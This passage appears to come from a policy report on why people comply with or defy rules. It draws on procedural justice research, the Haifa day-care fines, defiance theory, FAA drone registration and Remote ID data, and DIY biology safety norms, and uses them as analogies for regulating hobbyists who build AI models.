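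Tyler cites this trial as one in which legitimacy rose while crime fell, but the trial's surveys found no significant rise in legitimacy. If legitimacy didn't change, something else must have reduced crime. The surveys were not a strong test, though. In Houston, the pandemic forced interviewers to use the telephone, and only 109 people answered the second round. Other officers also did 39% to 52% of the policing on the streets in question, depending on the city.

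Experiments with imaginary police stops give further reason for doubt. In *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025), 2,003 American adults read about a traffic stop in which the officer's behaviour varied. The officer's behaviour affected how legitimate they thought the police were, but not whether they would comply. In a Dutch version, described in *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026), respondents suggested they would comply because society expects it, not necessarily because of anything the officer did.

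Defenders of the theory have several replies. Tyler argues that experiments in other fields already justify acting on it. Posch's thesis combined data from a Scottish field trial with online experiments and found that fair treatment does make people see the police as more legitimate. *Why do people cooperate with the police and criminal courts?* (2026) used surveys from 30 countries and found that, in most of them, fairness and legitimacy predicted cooperation with the police better than police effectiveness and fear of crime did.

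These replies support the link between fair treatment and legitimacy better than the link between legitimacy and obedience. *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) reviewed police programmes that tried to treat people more fairly. The programmes improved compliance and cooperation but not beliefs about legitimacy, much as in the hot-spot trial. Fair treatment may therefore improve compliance for reasons other than those Tyler gives.

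Nagin and Telep's scepticism may also apply less to AI rules than to laws against theft and violence. They doubt that polite policing will reduce these crimes partly because people have long accepted the laws against them. A new rule on publishing model weights has no such history of acceptance, so the way officials make and explain it could matter more, though nobody has tested this on hobbyists.

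### Habit, social pressure and internalised norms

The Dutch respondents' reason for complying was a social norm. People can follow the same norm from habit, under social pressure or because they have internalised it as their own standard, and the difference shows only when circumstances change. Suppose a hobbyist always names the original model when she publishes a fine-tuned version. If she does it from habit, because the upload form has a box for it, she may forget when the form changes. If she does it because others would complain, she stops when she posts under a throwaway name. If she has internalised the norm, she would feel like a cheat leaving out the credit, so she includes it even under a throwaway name. Social pressure has little effect on what people do on a home computer that nobody else can see.

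The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a more exact account in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She argues that people follow a social norm when they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). If either expectation is missing, they prefer not to conform. Habits and moral convictions don't depend on other people in this way.

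People can be influenced more by what others do than by what others approve of. Bicchieri and the economist Erte Xiao tested this with a game in which one player decides how to split some money with a stranger. When players learned that most earlier participants had approved of sharing but had kept the money, they tended to copy the behaviour. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues ran a similar test in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors steal pieces of fossilised wood. Visitors stole nearly 8% of the pieces that the researchers had marked when a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, but under 2% when a sign simply asked them not to take any.

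Officials who announce that thousands of hobbyists are ignoring a rule may therefore lead more of them to ignore it. Even without an announcement, forbidden models that stay up on a public repository change hobbyists' idea of what is normal and their estimate of the risk of breaking the rule.

### The Haifa day-care fines

Penalties can also weaken a norm. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents had to collect their children by four in the afternoon and a teacher had to stay behind if they were late. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. After twelve weeks, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

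The six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week before the fine, 16 while it was in force and nearly 19 after it ended. The other four, which had no fine, averaged 10, 9 and 8 over the same periods.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data can't distinguish between them. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared that the centre would expel their child. From the fine, they inferred that 10 shekels was probably the worst penalty they would face. The second is that the fine changed a norm. Parents had seen the teacher as a kind person whose patience they shouldn't abuse, and now they saw a service for sale that cost less than an hour of babysitting. When the fine ended, they kept using the service because it was now free.

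The two explanations have different implications for rules on AI models. If the fine worked as information, regulators can avoid the problem by making clear that repeat offenders face worse penalties. If it changed the norm, they should worry about any penalty that looks like a fee. A hobbyist who respects a model's licence out of courtesy to its creator might treat a $50 fine as the price of ignoring it, and that courtesy might not return after the fine is removed. The comparison is loose, though, because the Haifa parents knew the centre would always notice their lateness, whereas hobbyists can often break a rule unnoticed.

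In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment with records for each family. Lateness rose again after the fine, and it rose most among families who had been late most often before. In later online surveys that described the same situation, people expected a fine to make them more punctual and expected to return to their old behaviour once it ended. The surveys also found very little sign that the fine displaced social motives. Real parents' behaviour is better evidence than survey respondents' predictions, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law.

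A French town had more success with fines. In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining parents who were late to collect their children from its 32 after-school centres. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, as Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction*. The town had involved parents in designing the fine and justified it by pointing to the trouble lateness caused staff. The amount depended on how late the parents were and on their income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases.

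Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features, but the town introduced them together, so nobody can tell which one mattered. The comparison also covers only two consecutive years in a single town. Still, Asnières is a counterexample to Tyler and Mentovich's warning in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023) that threats can undermine people's own commitment to rules. Deschamps and Pénin think a penalty can even protect a norm. Parents try to be punctual because they believe other parents are, and they may stop trying if they see others arrive late without consequences.

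### When punishment increases offending

Nothing suggests that the Haifa parents were angry about the fine. Defiance, by contrast, is a reaction against the rule or the punishment. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman proposed a theory of it in 1993, and Bouffard summarises it in *Defiance Theory & Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*. Punishment makes people offend more when four conditions hold together:

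- they consider the punishment unfair;
- they have weak ties to society;
- they feel that it brands them as bad people;
- they refuse to feel ashamed.

The third condition draws on the criminologist John Braithwaite's distinction between shaming that turns offenders into outcasts and shaming that condemns the act but maintains a bond of respect with the person (Braithwaite, 1993). A repository that deletes a model and explains why comes closer to the second kind than one that deletes the user's whole account and calls him a criminal.

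Social ties matter because people with more to lose have more reason to accept a punishment. In Sherman's Milwaukee experiment, arresting men for domestic violence seemed to reduce further violence by those who had jobs and increase it among the unemployed. *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, the paper in which Sherman set out the theory, also takes into account whether people feel alienated from the authority punishing them. Many hobbyists, such as a software engineer with a mortgage and two children, should be easy to deter judging by their ties to society, but they may have no ties to an AI regulator.

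The theory is better at explaining defiance afterwards than at predicting it. Sherman (2014), in *Experiments in criminal sanctions*, concedes that nobody can reliably predict when punishment will reduce crime, increase it or have no effect. Braithwaite (2018) argues that defiance outweighs deterrence in most circumstances, which seems too confident if Sherman is right.

Most hobbyists will never be punished, so the more relevant part of Sherman's theory is general defiance, in which a group reacts to the punishment of one of its members. A rule may even provoke people before anyone has enforced it. In his 1966 theory of reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm argued that people want a freedom more when somebody threatens to take it away.

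### Postures and excuses

People can resent an authority and still do as it asks. The social scientist Valerie Braithwaite studied Australians' attitudes to their tax office and described five "motivational postures": commitment, capitulation, resistance, disengagement and game-playing. A person can hold more than one posture at once, and their postures can change.

Under a hypothetical law that requires hobbyists to register before they publish a model, a committed hobbyist registers because she thinks the law is right. One who capitulates has no strong view but accepts that the authority is in charge and wants no trouble. A resister thinks the authority treats people like her unfairly and complains loudly, though she may well register. A disengaged hobbyist no longer cares what the authority wants. A game-player looks for a way round the law, perhaps by publishing only a small file of changes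 to somebody else's model and arguing that the file isn't a model.

Valerie Braithwaite thinks resisters are easier to win back than people who are disengaged or playing games with the rules, because resisters still want the authority to behave better. If she is right, a regulator should worry more about getting no responses to a consultation than about getting many angry ones.

Those who do break a rule often have a justification ready. In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described five that young offenders used. The hobbyist's versions here are invented:

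| Justification | What a hobbyist programmer might say (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Denial of responsibility | "I just merged two models. I can't control what comes out." |
| Denial of injury | "It's a file full of numbers. Who exactly did I hurt by uploading it?" |
| Denial of the victim | "They trained it on everyone else's work, so they can't complain when I copy it." |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "The people who wrote this law couldn't install Python." |
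| Appeal to higher loyalties | "Half the people on our server are waiting for this model. I'm not letting them down." |

Sykes and Matza thought that most young offenders accepted ordinary morality and needed excuses to escape their guilt. A hobbyist who denies that her upload hurt anyone concedes that hurting people would be wrong, and evidence of harm might change her mind. Someone who thinks the state shouldn't regulate software doesn't need the excuse. It's often hard to tell whether an excuse made the offence possible or came afterwards, so justifications posted on a forum are weak evidence of why people broke a rule.

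### Openness and distrust of permission

Many programmers belong to a culture in which breaking some rules needs no excuse. In *Hackers* (1984), the journalist Steven Levy described an ethic among early computer enthusiasts that included free access to information and mistrust of authority. People who hold such views see publishing code as generous and feel insulted if they have to ask permission first.

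This could strengthen defiance in several ways. A rule that requires permission will seem unfair from the start. A programmer whose friends admire him for breaking it has no reason to feel ashamed, and punishment may raise his standing. He may also care more about belonging to that group than about what any official thinks of him. Chan, Bradford and Stott, in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing*, pooled 123 studies and found that social identity partly explains why fair treatment by police is associated with police legitimacy. If officials gain legitimacy by making people feel part of the community they represent, they will find it harder to gain legitimacy among people who identify with a different community.

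Such defiance broke out in 2007, when the body that licensed the copy protection on high-definition film discs demanded that websites remove a 32-character key that could help people bypass it. Digg, a news-sharing site, complied, but its users flooded the site with the key until Digg stopped removing it. Within days the key was on hundreds of thousands of web pages, though most of the people who posted it probably had no plans to copy a disc.

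The same culture can be strict about its own rules. Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, keeps software out of its main collection if the licence restricts who may use it or for what purpose. Researchers at the University of Minnesota once submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as an experiment. In 2021 a senior maintainer responded by banning the entire university from contributing, a broader and faster punishment than most courts would impose.

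Programmers who distrust official permission can accept these rules because they had a say in making them and can see the point of them. Enforcement is also easy, since contributors work in public and depend on reviewers who can reject their code. A regulator might therefore get more compliance by persuading a project to adopt a rule as its own than by imposing it from outside. That won't work if the rule conflicts with openness. If a law required every model's licence to forbid certain uses, a project with Debian's rules would have to reject any model that obeyed the law.

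### Telling defiance from other causes

When many people break a rule, it's tempting to conclude that they are defying it. They may simply not know about it, be unable to comply or not care. These causes call for different remedies, and each has its own pattern:

| Cause | What an observer would see | What should raise compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | People carry on as before and can't describe the rule | Telling them about it |
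| Inability | People know the rule, and some try to comply and fail | An easier or cheaper way to comply |
| Indifference | People know the rule and could comply, but carry on as before | Less effort, or a higher chance of detection |
| Defiance | People who know the rule and could comply do the forbidden thing more than before | A fairer rule; harsher penalties may backfire |

The crucial evidence that a rule provokes defiance is an increase in the forbidden act among people who know the rule and could follow it, compared with similar people whom the rule doesn't cover. Researchers have to count acts rather than offences, because when a new law bans a type of upload, offences rise even if nobody changes what they do.

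In an invented example, 1,000 hobbyists each publish two models a month, and a new law requires them to register first. Six months later 300 have registered, a compliance rate of 30%. Of the other 700, 400 have never heard of the law, 100 gave up because the form asks for a company number, and 200 could register but haven't. If those 200 still publish two models each a month, the law hasn't provoked them. If they now publish three each, while similar hobbyists abroad still publish two, the law has probably provoked them into publishing 200 extra models a month. Even then, the other 500 failed to register for reasons unrelated to defiance.

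An increase doesn't by itself prove defiance. People may rush to publish or download models before a ban starts, and the numbers should then fall soon afterwards. They may also treat the penalty as a price, like the parents in Haifa. A much larger penalty should deter these people, but defiant people may carry on or break the rule more. Defiant people also tend to break the rule openly, partly because they want others to see it, while people who merely find a rule inconvenient have no reason to publicize breaking it.

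Refusal on principle is harder to classify. A volunteer Linux developer who refuses to build in the age signal that a Californian law requires may be doing what she did before the law, so the law hasn't increased the behavior it prohibits. But she isn't indifferent to it. One way to test whether she objects to the rule itself is to offer her finished, tested code that she only has to accept. A developer who lacked the time or skill would take it, and so would most of those who didn't care. If she turns it down, she objects to the rule.

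## Drone pilots and the duty to register and broadcast identity

Much like hobbyist AI builders today, American drone hobbyists took up a cheap new technology, mostly for fun, when hardly any law applied to them. Since 2015 they have had to register with the government, and since March 2024 most of their drones have had to broadcast an identity number and a position in flight. Some pilots bought drones that do this automatically, while others had to buy a device and attach it. Comparing the two groups is a good way to test how much compliance depends on the effort a rule demands.

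### From registration to Remote ID

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened an online register for hobbyists on 21 December 2015. Anyone who flew a drone or model aircraft weighing between 250 grams (0.55 pounds) and 25 kilograms had to register, and one registration covered all the aircraft they owned. John Taylor, a hobbyist and lawyer, sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court agreed with him that the register broke a 2012 law forbidding the FAA to make new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored the duty to register in December 2017 and, as the FAA notes in its 2026 forecast for new kinds of aircraft, repealed the 2012 restriction the following year. If Tyler is right about legitimacy, the defeat in court should have made hobbyists less willing to register. The register lists only the people who signed up, so it can't be used to tell whether this happened.

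The duty to broadcast, called Remote ID, came in a rule of January 2021. A drone with Remote ID uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to transmit a serial number, its position, altitude and speed, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but only the FAA can match the number to an owner. GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes three ways to comply:

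- flying a drone with Remote ID built in;
- attaching a small transmitter called a broadcast module;
- flying without a signal at a site the FAA has approved at the request of a model aircraft club or a school.

Manufacturers had to build Remote ID into drones from September 2022, and pilots had to comply by 16 September 2023. Days before the pilots' deadline, the FAA announced that it might overlook violations for six months, because Remote ID modules were scarce and it had a backlog of applications for approved sites. The FAA (2024) ended this grace period on 16 March 2024 and warned pilots that they could be fined and lose their licences.

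### What pilots planned to do

Shortly before the original deadline, the Pilot Institute, a drone training company, asked pilots whether they planned to comply and received 2,084 replies. Of the recreational flyers, 12% said they would not comply, according to the company's open letter published by the trade news site DroneXL (2023).

That 12% is a rough guide at best. The Pilot Institute gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, but that assumes a random sample, and these pilots were volunteers who probably cared about Remote ID more than most. Of the respondents, 66% flew under Part 107, the FAA's rules for commercial and other non-recreational flights, and 53% flew under the recreational rules, with some doing both. Hobbyists who had never heard of the rule were unlikely to answer a drone school's survey about it, and nobody checked later what the 12% did.

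Pilots said they did not comply because of privacy, safety, and the price, availability and weight of the modules. Privacy and perhaps safety are objections to the rule itself. The other three are practical problems, and they were serious in 2023. About 51% of respondents owned at least one drone that needed a module, but only 3% had received one. Of the pilots who needed a module, 42% had held off ordering one because of the price. Slightly more than half expected delays to force them to break the rule, either because modules were on back order or because DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, would not make their drones compliant until December.

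The cheapest self-contained broadcast module cost $130, and its manufacturer was supplying 150 a week. The Pilot Institute estimated that American pilots needed about 365,000. At that rate, the company would have taken 47 years to supply them all by itself, though five others had approval to sell modules. Anyone counting violations in September 2023 would have found many, mostly by people with no practical way to comply.

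### Built-in and add-on Remote ID

The best later figures come from April 2025, more than a year after the grace period ended. The FAA gave them to ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones on its behalf, and they appear in ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025). The percentages here follow from the totals in that study:

| What the registration lists | Recreational (456,169 registrations) | Part 107 (415,095 registrations) |
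| --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in Remote ID | 23.2% | 40.7% |
| Add-on module | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| Neither | 69.5% | 50.0% |

These figures come from entries in a database, although *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) describes them as the shares of drones that were "actually broadcasting". A pilot whose drone broadcasts on every flight may never have entered its serial number. The two columns also count different things, since a recreational registration covers a person and a Part 107 registration covers a single aircraft. Part 107 also includes some hobbyists. In the FAA's survey for 2025, 27% of the pilots registered under it had flown only for fun.

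In a December 2025 count published by Rupprecht Law, the aviation lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht searched the FAA's register of conventional aircraft and drones above 25 kilograms, which is separate from the hobbyist register. He looked only at four makes he often deals with, many of them crop-spraying drones, so his results don't describe drone pilots generally. Of 7,459 registrations, 4,630 had serial numbers that didn't match the manufacturer's approved Remote ID numbers. Only 18 of those listed a module instead, so about 62% of all the registrations appeared to break the rule. Some of this may be bad paperwork, because Rupprecht thinks many owners entered the number on the airframe and assumed the manufacturer had handled the rest.

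All three sources can be used to work out how many of the drones or owners without built-in Remote ID had obtained a module.

| Who was counted | Date | Without built-in Remote ID | Of these, had or listed a module |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers in the Pilot Institute survey who needed a module | September 2023 | about 1,060 people | 6% |
| Recreational registrations | April 2025 | about 350,000 | 9% |
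| Part 107 registrations | April 2025 | about 246,000 | 16% |
| Large drones of four makes | December 2025 | 4,630 | 0.4% |

The true compliance rate among people without built-in Remote ID must be higher than the rate in the last column, because some of them fly only at approved sites, some have stopped flying, and some own compliant drones they have never listed. But even among Part 107 pilots, who had more to lose, fewer than one in six registrations without the built-in function listed a module. Almost none of the farm operators in Rupprecht's count listed one, though their businesses depend on FAA approval. Ignorance and inconvenience seem to explain this better than defiance does.

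No equivalent percentage exists for drones with Remote ID built in, because nobody has tested a random sample of them in flight. Their pilots have much less to do, though, since the drone broadcasts by itself and the owner only has to add its serial number to the registration. In February 2024, ASSURE's equipment recorded a DJI Mini 3 hitting the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis at about 658 feet and falling to the street. The drone was transmitting Remote ID, although it weighed about 249 grams and a hobbyist would not have needed Remote ID to fly it.

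The previous section suggested offering reluctant programmers finished code to see whether they objected to a rule or only to the work. Built-in Remote ID is a similar offer, and most pilots took it, since ASSURE found that they favour new drones that include it. This doesn't prove they approve of the rule, because a pilot who wanted a new camera drone above 250 grams in 2024 would have had trouble finding one without Remote ID.

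### Relying on the manufacturer

When Remote ID is built into a drone, the pilot's compliance depends on whether the manufacturer implemented it correctly. SkySafe, which sells drone tracking, examined seven brands around the time enforcement began. According to DroneDJ's *Most drone makers not ready for Remote ID, study shows*, only Skydio had fully followed the technical standard. DJI had minor faults, such as inconsistent altitude readings. Among Parrot drones that were broadcasting, 43% sent identifiers in the wrong format, and an EXO drone that was supposed to have built-in Remote ID sent nothing SkySafe could detect. SkySafe has a commercial interest in the subject, but its findings raise the question of who is legally at fault when a pilot flies a drone whose built-in Remote ID doesn't meet the standard.

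A manufacturer can also remove a safeguard. DJI used to include geofencing, software that stopped its drones from entering certain restricted areas. The law never required it, and DJI had dropped it in the United States by early 2025. ASSURE expects more flights over protected places as a result. The decision affects nearly the whole hobby, because DJI made more than 96% of the drones detected in ASSURE's follow-up study, according to DroneXL (2026).

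Regulators had to influence only a handful of drone makers, and hundreds of thousands of pilots then complied by buying a popular drone. A rule for hobbyist AI builders could work the same way if a repository's upload page automatically recorded which model a fine-tuned version came from. If every hobbyist had to install a separate labelling tool, most probably wouldn't, judging by the figures for drone modules. A safeguard inside the model itself is harder to rely on, because someone who fine-tunes the model changes the part that contains the safeguard. In this respect she is more like someone who builds her own drone than a DJI customer.

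### Home-builders and their clubs

Remote ID stood to cost people who build their own aircraft the most. In the FAA's survey for 2025, hobbyists who called themselves only model aircraft flyers owned 13.5 aircraft on average, compared with 1.8 for those who flew only drones. Model aircraft are mostly fixed-wing planes, and few came with Remote ID. If each had needed its own $130 module, the average model flyer would have paid about $1,750.

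The FAA avoided this in two ways. It let owners move a single module between aircraft, and it approved 2,655 sites where nobody needs one. Model flyers already flew mostly at club fields. They reported an average of 143 flights for 2025, 120 of them at flying sites, while people who flew only drones reported an average of 26, three of them at flying sites. The survey defines a flying site slightly more broadly than the FAA's approved list does, but for most model flyers the easiest way to comply was to keep flying where they already did.

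The approved sites are less useful to builders who have no club. Many pilots of first-person-view drones, which they steer through video goggles, assemble their aircraft from parts and fly them wherever there is space. They can't apply for a site as individuals, so they need a module to fly outside the clubs' sites. No figures exist for how many have one. ASSURE's receivers can't detect a drone that doesn't broadcast, so its data leave out the pilots who break the rule by flying without a module.

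### Missing from the register

The duty to register has existed for much longer, but its compliance rate is just as uncertain. FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) gives 371,334 recreational registrations in November 2025 and 1,226,168 certificates for the safety test that every recreational flyer must pass. The ratio of registrations to certificates, 30%, doesn't measure compliance because the certificates never expire and so include people who took the test and then gave up the hobby. They also include people who fly only drones under 250 grams, who have to take the test but don't have to register.

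The FAA's annual surveys don't show how many drone pilots comply with these rules. For its *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2023*, the agency invited 60,162 people, of whom 26.2% responded. It took all their addresses from its own registers, so it could not have reached unregistered pilots, and it published nothing on Remote ID compliance. DroneXL's view that many hobbyists don't know they have to register or don't bother is plausible, but the site offers no measurements.

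The register is also shrinking. In 2025 an average of 4,782 new hobbyists joined each month, while 7,689 registrations lapsed or were withdrawn by their owners. The FAA thinks recreational flying itself is declining after a burst of interest during the pandemic, which could explain the drop without a boycott. Lapses were most common in 2023, at 16,348 a month, before Remote ID enforcement began. Some pilots might also have let their registrations lapse because they had switched to lighter drones. We can't tell from these figures how many hobbyists quit and how many kept flying illegally.

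### Who is listening?

Remote ID should make drone pilots easier to catch, but only if somebody receives the signal and can act on it. In that case, research on the certainty of being caught would predict that pilots obey other rules more.

When the GAO asked in 2024, local police knew little about Remote ID, and the FAA had given them no material on how to use it. An officer who wanted an owner's name had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also worked on matters such as drug smuggling. The agents typically answered within 48 hours, while the average recreational flight in the FAA's 2023 survey lasted 14 minutes. All seven police agencies that the GAO interviewed considered the delay a serious obstacle. An officer with the right phone app could find the pilot without the name, but only within range of the signal, which one supplier of receivers put at about three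 nautical miles in towns and seven in the countryside.

The FAA and the Department of Homeland Security were working on direct access for police but had no timetable. According to Drone Industry Review (2025), a June 2025 executive order called for automated access in near real time.

ASSURE's recordings suggest that broadcasting alone doesn't make pilots careful. Of 6,037 flights with altitude data, all by drones that were broadcasting their positions, about 22% went above 400 feet, the general legal limit. Some had permission or were near tall buildings, where commercial pilots may fly higher, but ASSURE suspects that the flights above 500 feet were more often recreational. In the follow-up study, 58% of flights in mapped areas around airports exceeded the altitude shown on the FAA's map. These pilots may not have known the limits, or may have realised that nobody was monitoring them. Either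 way, the built-in function made the drones broadcast, but the rules that pilots had to follow themselves remained about as weakly enforced as before.

### Fines and the change of policy in 2026

The penalties for drone violations are large but rare. The FAA can fine a pilot up to $75,000 per violation (FAA, 2026). In February 2026 it announced fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 flights between 2023 and 2025, and action against eight pilots' licences in 2025. Its examples were flights near a wildfire, a Super Bowl, a music festival and Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida home. None was for a missing Remote ID signal. In August 2024 the agency had proposed fines totalling $341,413 for 27 operators, or about $12,600 each (DroneXL, 2026).

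The FAA estimates that registered pilots made about 42 million flights in 2023. If they flew as much in 2024 and 2025, and one flight in ten broke a rule, they would have committed about 12.6 million violations over the three years. Even if the FAA had imposed a hundred times as many fines as the 18 it announced, the chance of a fine would be about one in 7,000 per violation.

Until recently the FAA dealt informally with careless drone pilots who were willing to improve. A 21 January 2026 bulletin ended this for most violations. Legal action is now mandatory when a flight endangers the public, enters restricted airspace or helps someone commit another crime. The previous strict policy covered only licensed pilots, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association, so the change particularly affects hobbyists, who don't need a licence.

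In April 2026 the FAA added a programme called DETER (Federal Register, 2026). Individuals who commit a first violation can accept a reduced penalty if they admit liability, give up their right to appeal and settle within ten days of the FAA issuing the notice. This is a rare deliberate attempt to speed up punishment. It may reduce legitimacy, since pilots get the lower penalty by giving up the kind of hearing that Tyler's Chicago drivers wanted.

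The FAA applies DETER only at places and times it selects, starting with busy events such as the football World Cup in the summer of 2026. Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026) reported that authorities had seized more than 500 drones between the start of the tournament and early July. One of the people facing charges was a 26-year-old Texan who flew too close to a World Cup event while trying to film a church in Houston. He seems more likely to have been unaware of the restriction than to have been defying it.

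The seizures probably raised the perceived risk of flying near a stadium. They are unlikely to worry a hobbyist flying a home-built drone over an empty field, because a missing Remote ID signal alone is not one of the three grounds for mandatory action. If the Swedish file-sharing law is any guide, the effect near stadiums will fade unless enforcement continues.

### The 250-gram line

Some pilots avoided both duties lawfully by flying lighter drones. A drone that weighs 250 grams or less needs neither registration nor Remote ID if the owner flies it only for recreation. In the Pilot Institute survey, 10% of respondents said they would use this exemption.

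Manufacturers made it easy for hobbyists to buy a drone under the 250-gram registration limit. In 2019 DJI released the Mavic Mini, a folding camera drone weighing 249 grams, and later models in the Mini series stayed just under the limit with a standard battery. By 2025 the Mini 4 Pro accounted for 19% of the drones in ASSURE's follow-up study, more than any other model.

Designing to a threshold means adjusting a product so that it falls just outside a rule. It leaves a recognisable pattern, with many products immediately below the line and few immediately above it. ASSURE's first study sorted 2,187 detected drones by weight:

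| Weight class | Drones detected | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.55 lb (250 g) | 708 | 32.4% |
| 0.55 to 1 lb | 55 | 2.5% |
| 1 to 1.5 lb | 265 | 12.1% |
| 1.5 to 2 lb | 554 | 25.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 lb | 497 | 22.7% |
| Over 2.5 lb | 108 | 4.9% |

The lightest class contains almost 13 times as many drones as the next one up, and the real gap is probably larger, since many light drones don't have to broadcast. People also like small drones because they are cheap and fit in a pocket, so the table can't prove that the law caused the pattern. Japan provides better evidence. Its limit in 2019 was 200 grams, and the Mavic Mini that DJI sold there had a smaller battery and weighed 199 grams, which is hard to explain by convenience.

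This is legal, and it benefits the public because a lighter drone generally does less damage when it falls. But weight is only a rough measure of danger. The drone that hit the tower in Indianapolis was light enough to be exempt, and it was falling at about 66 miles an hour when it neared the ground. The exemption also depends on why someone is flying. A hobbyist can film her own wedding guests with an unregistered Mini, but if she films a stranger's wedding for money, she must register the same drone and broadcast from it. ASSURE could find no reliable way to use the signal to distinguish recreational flights from paid ones.

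Regulators can respond by changing the weight limit or adding a second test, and those who set computing-power thresholds for AI would face the same choice. Japan lowered its limit to 100 grams in 2022. The European Union kept its limit at 250 grams but also requires owners of lighter drones to register if the drone has a camera, unless it counts as a toy. The camera test is harder for manufacturers to avoid, because they can make a battery slightly lighter but can't remove the camera from a camera drone.

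## Do-it-yourself biologists and community safety rules

Do-it-yourself (DIY) biologists, who experiment outside universities and companies, wrote many of their own safety rules and enforce them on one another, whereas the FAA wrote the rules for drone pilots. Their record matters for AI because the obvious alternative to regulating hobbyists is to let them regulate themselves.

### Shared laboratories

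Do-it-yourself biology took shape in American cities in the 2000s, as second-hand laboratory equipment became cheap. In 2008 Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell started a message board, DIYbio.org, and within two years people who had been experimenting in kitchens and garages were renting space together. Genspace in Brooklyn was the first of these community laboratories in the United States, and BioCurious in Silicon Valley followed. Members paid roughly $85 to $100 a month, according to *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013).

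Many do-it-yourself biology projects are modest. *DIY Bio* (Ikemoto, 2017) mentions three German journalists who spent €3,500 and several months on a test to identify the fish in sushi. Do-it-yourself biologists are often highly trained, though. *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025) describes a 2021 survey in which 76% of respondents had a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one.

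### The Wilson Center survey

Grushkin and colleagues ran the first survey of do-it-yourself biologists for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, between January and March 2013. They received 359 replies. Of the 305 people who said where they worked, 23 (8%) worked only at home. Nearly all respondents used organisms that don't cause disease. Twelve of 210 had done work that calls for the next level of precautions, mostly with human cells.

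Three-quarters of respondents wanted no additional government oversight at the time, but only 57% also ruled it out for the future. A large minority would therefore accept rules if the danger grew, though they disagreed about what form the rules should take. Some wanted the same treatment as universities and companies, some wanted the state to regulate organisms and equipment instead of people, and others thought it should depend on how the technology developed.

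The 8% figure for people who worked only at home is probably too low. Grushkin and colleagues recruited through DIYbio.org, the online forums of shared workshops and laboratories, and community leaders. People who worked alone and read none of these would not have seen the survey, and people who ignored safety rules had little reason to fill it in. If people who worked only at home were a fifth as likely to reply as everyone else, each of their replies would represent five times as many people, and their true share would be (8 × 5) / (8 × 5 + 92), or 30%. The survey team estimated that it had reached 8% to 12% of the community, but it used the same message board and laboratories to estimate the community's size. Grushkin was a co-founder of Genspace, and Bobe advised on the questions.

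The survey's breakdown of workplaces is more useful for judging how far shared norms might reach. It implies that 79 respondents did at least some of their work at home, and that 56 of them also used a community laboratory, a shared workshop or an institutional laboratory, where other people could teach them the rules and ask about their work. Eireiner's (2025) survey, which had 152 usable responses, can't show how many people have no such contact, because it too reached people mainly through online groups. In *Envisioning grassroots science*, Eireiner acknowledges that the research may under-represent people who work at home.

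### Codes, experts and the laboratory door

In 2011 delegates from DIY biology groups drafted two codes of ethics, one European and one American. On safety, both say only "Adopt safe practices." The European draft adds that people should remain accountable for upholding the code. Neither code has a penalty, and not everyone signed. A newcomer can learn from such a code what other people expect of her, which Bicchieri considers one of the two parts of a social norm, but not what to do with her waste.

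DIYbio.org tried to fill that gap in January 2013 with Ask a Biosafety Expert, a free service where hobbyists could ask professional safety officers questions. It could help only hobbyists who knew they had a question and wanted the answer. The service ran for several years, according to the organisation's *Safety* page.

Community laboratories have more power because they decide who can use their space. At Genspace, the directors assess each new member and project. When they lack the expertise, they consult outside advisers recruited in December 2011, according to The Scientist's *DIYbio low risk high potential*. BioCurious requires everyone who uses its wet laboratory to take a safety orientation, whatever their education. Its safety committee can approve, change or reject an experiment with an organism that isn't on its approved list, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. Biomakespace,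 in Cambridge, England, requires the same risk assessment as a mainstream laboratory, according to Wellcome Collection.

This is close to what deterrence research recommends. Members work side by side, so somebody will probably notice a breach, and the directors can exclude whoever is responsible the same evening. Exclusion is a serious loss for a person who can't afford a laboratory at home. However, published accounts describe the rules much better than how often laboratories have rejected projects or expelled anyone. One hint of laxity in the Wilson Center survey is that eight of 212 respondents disposed of waste at university laboratories, possibly without permission.

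The arrangement also depends on people having to share expensive equipment, whereas a hobbyist can fine-tune a small model on her own computer. The nearest equivalents to a laboratory that controls who can enter are the repository where she publishes the model and, if she rents computing power, the company that supplies it.

### The biosafety board of Just One Giant Lab

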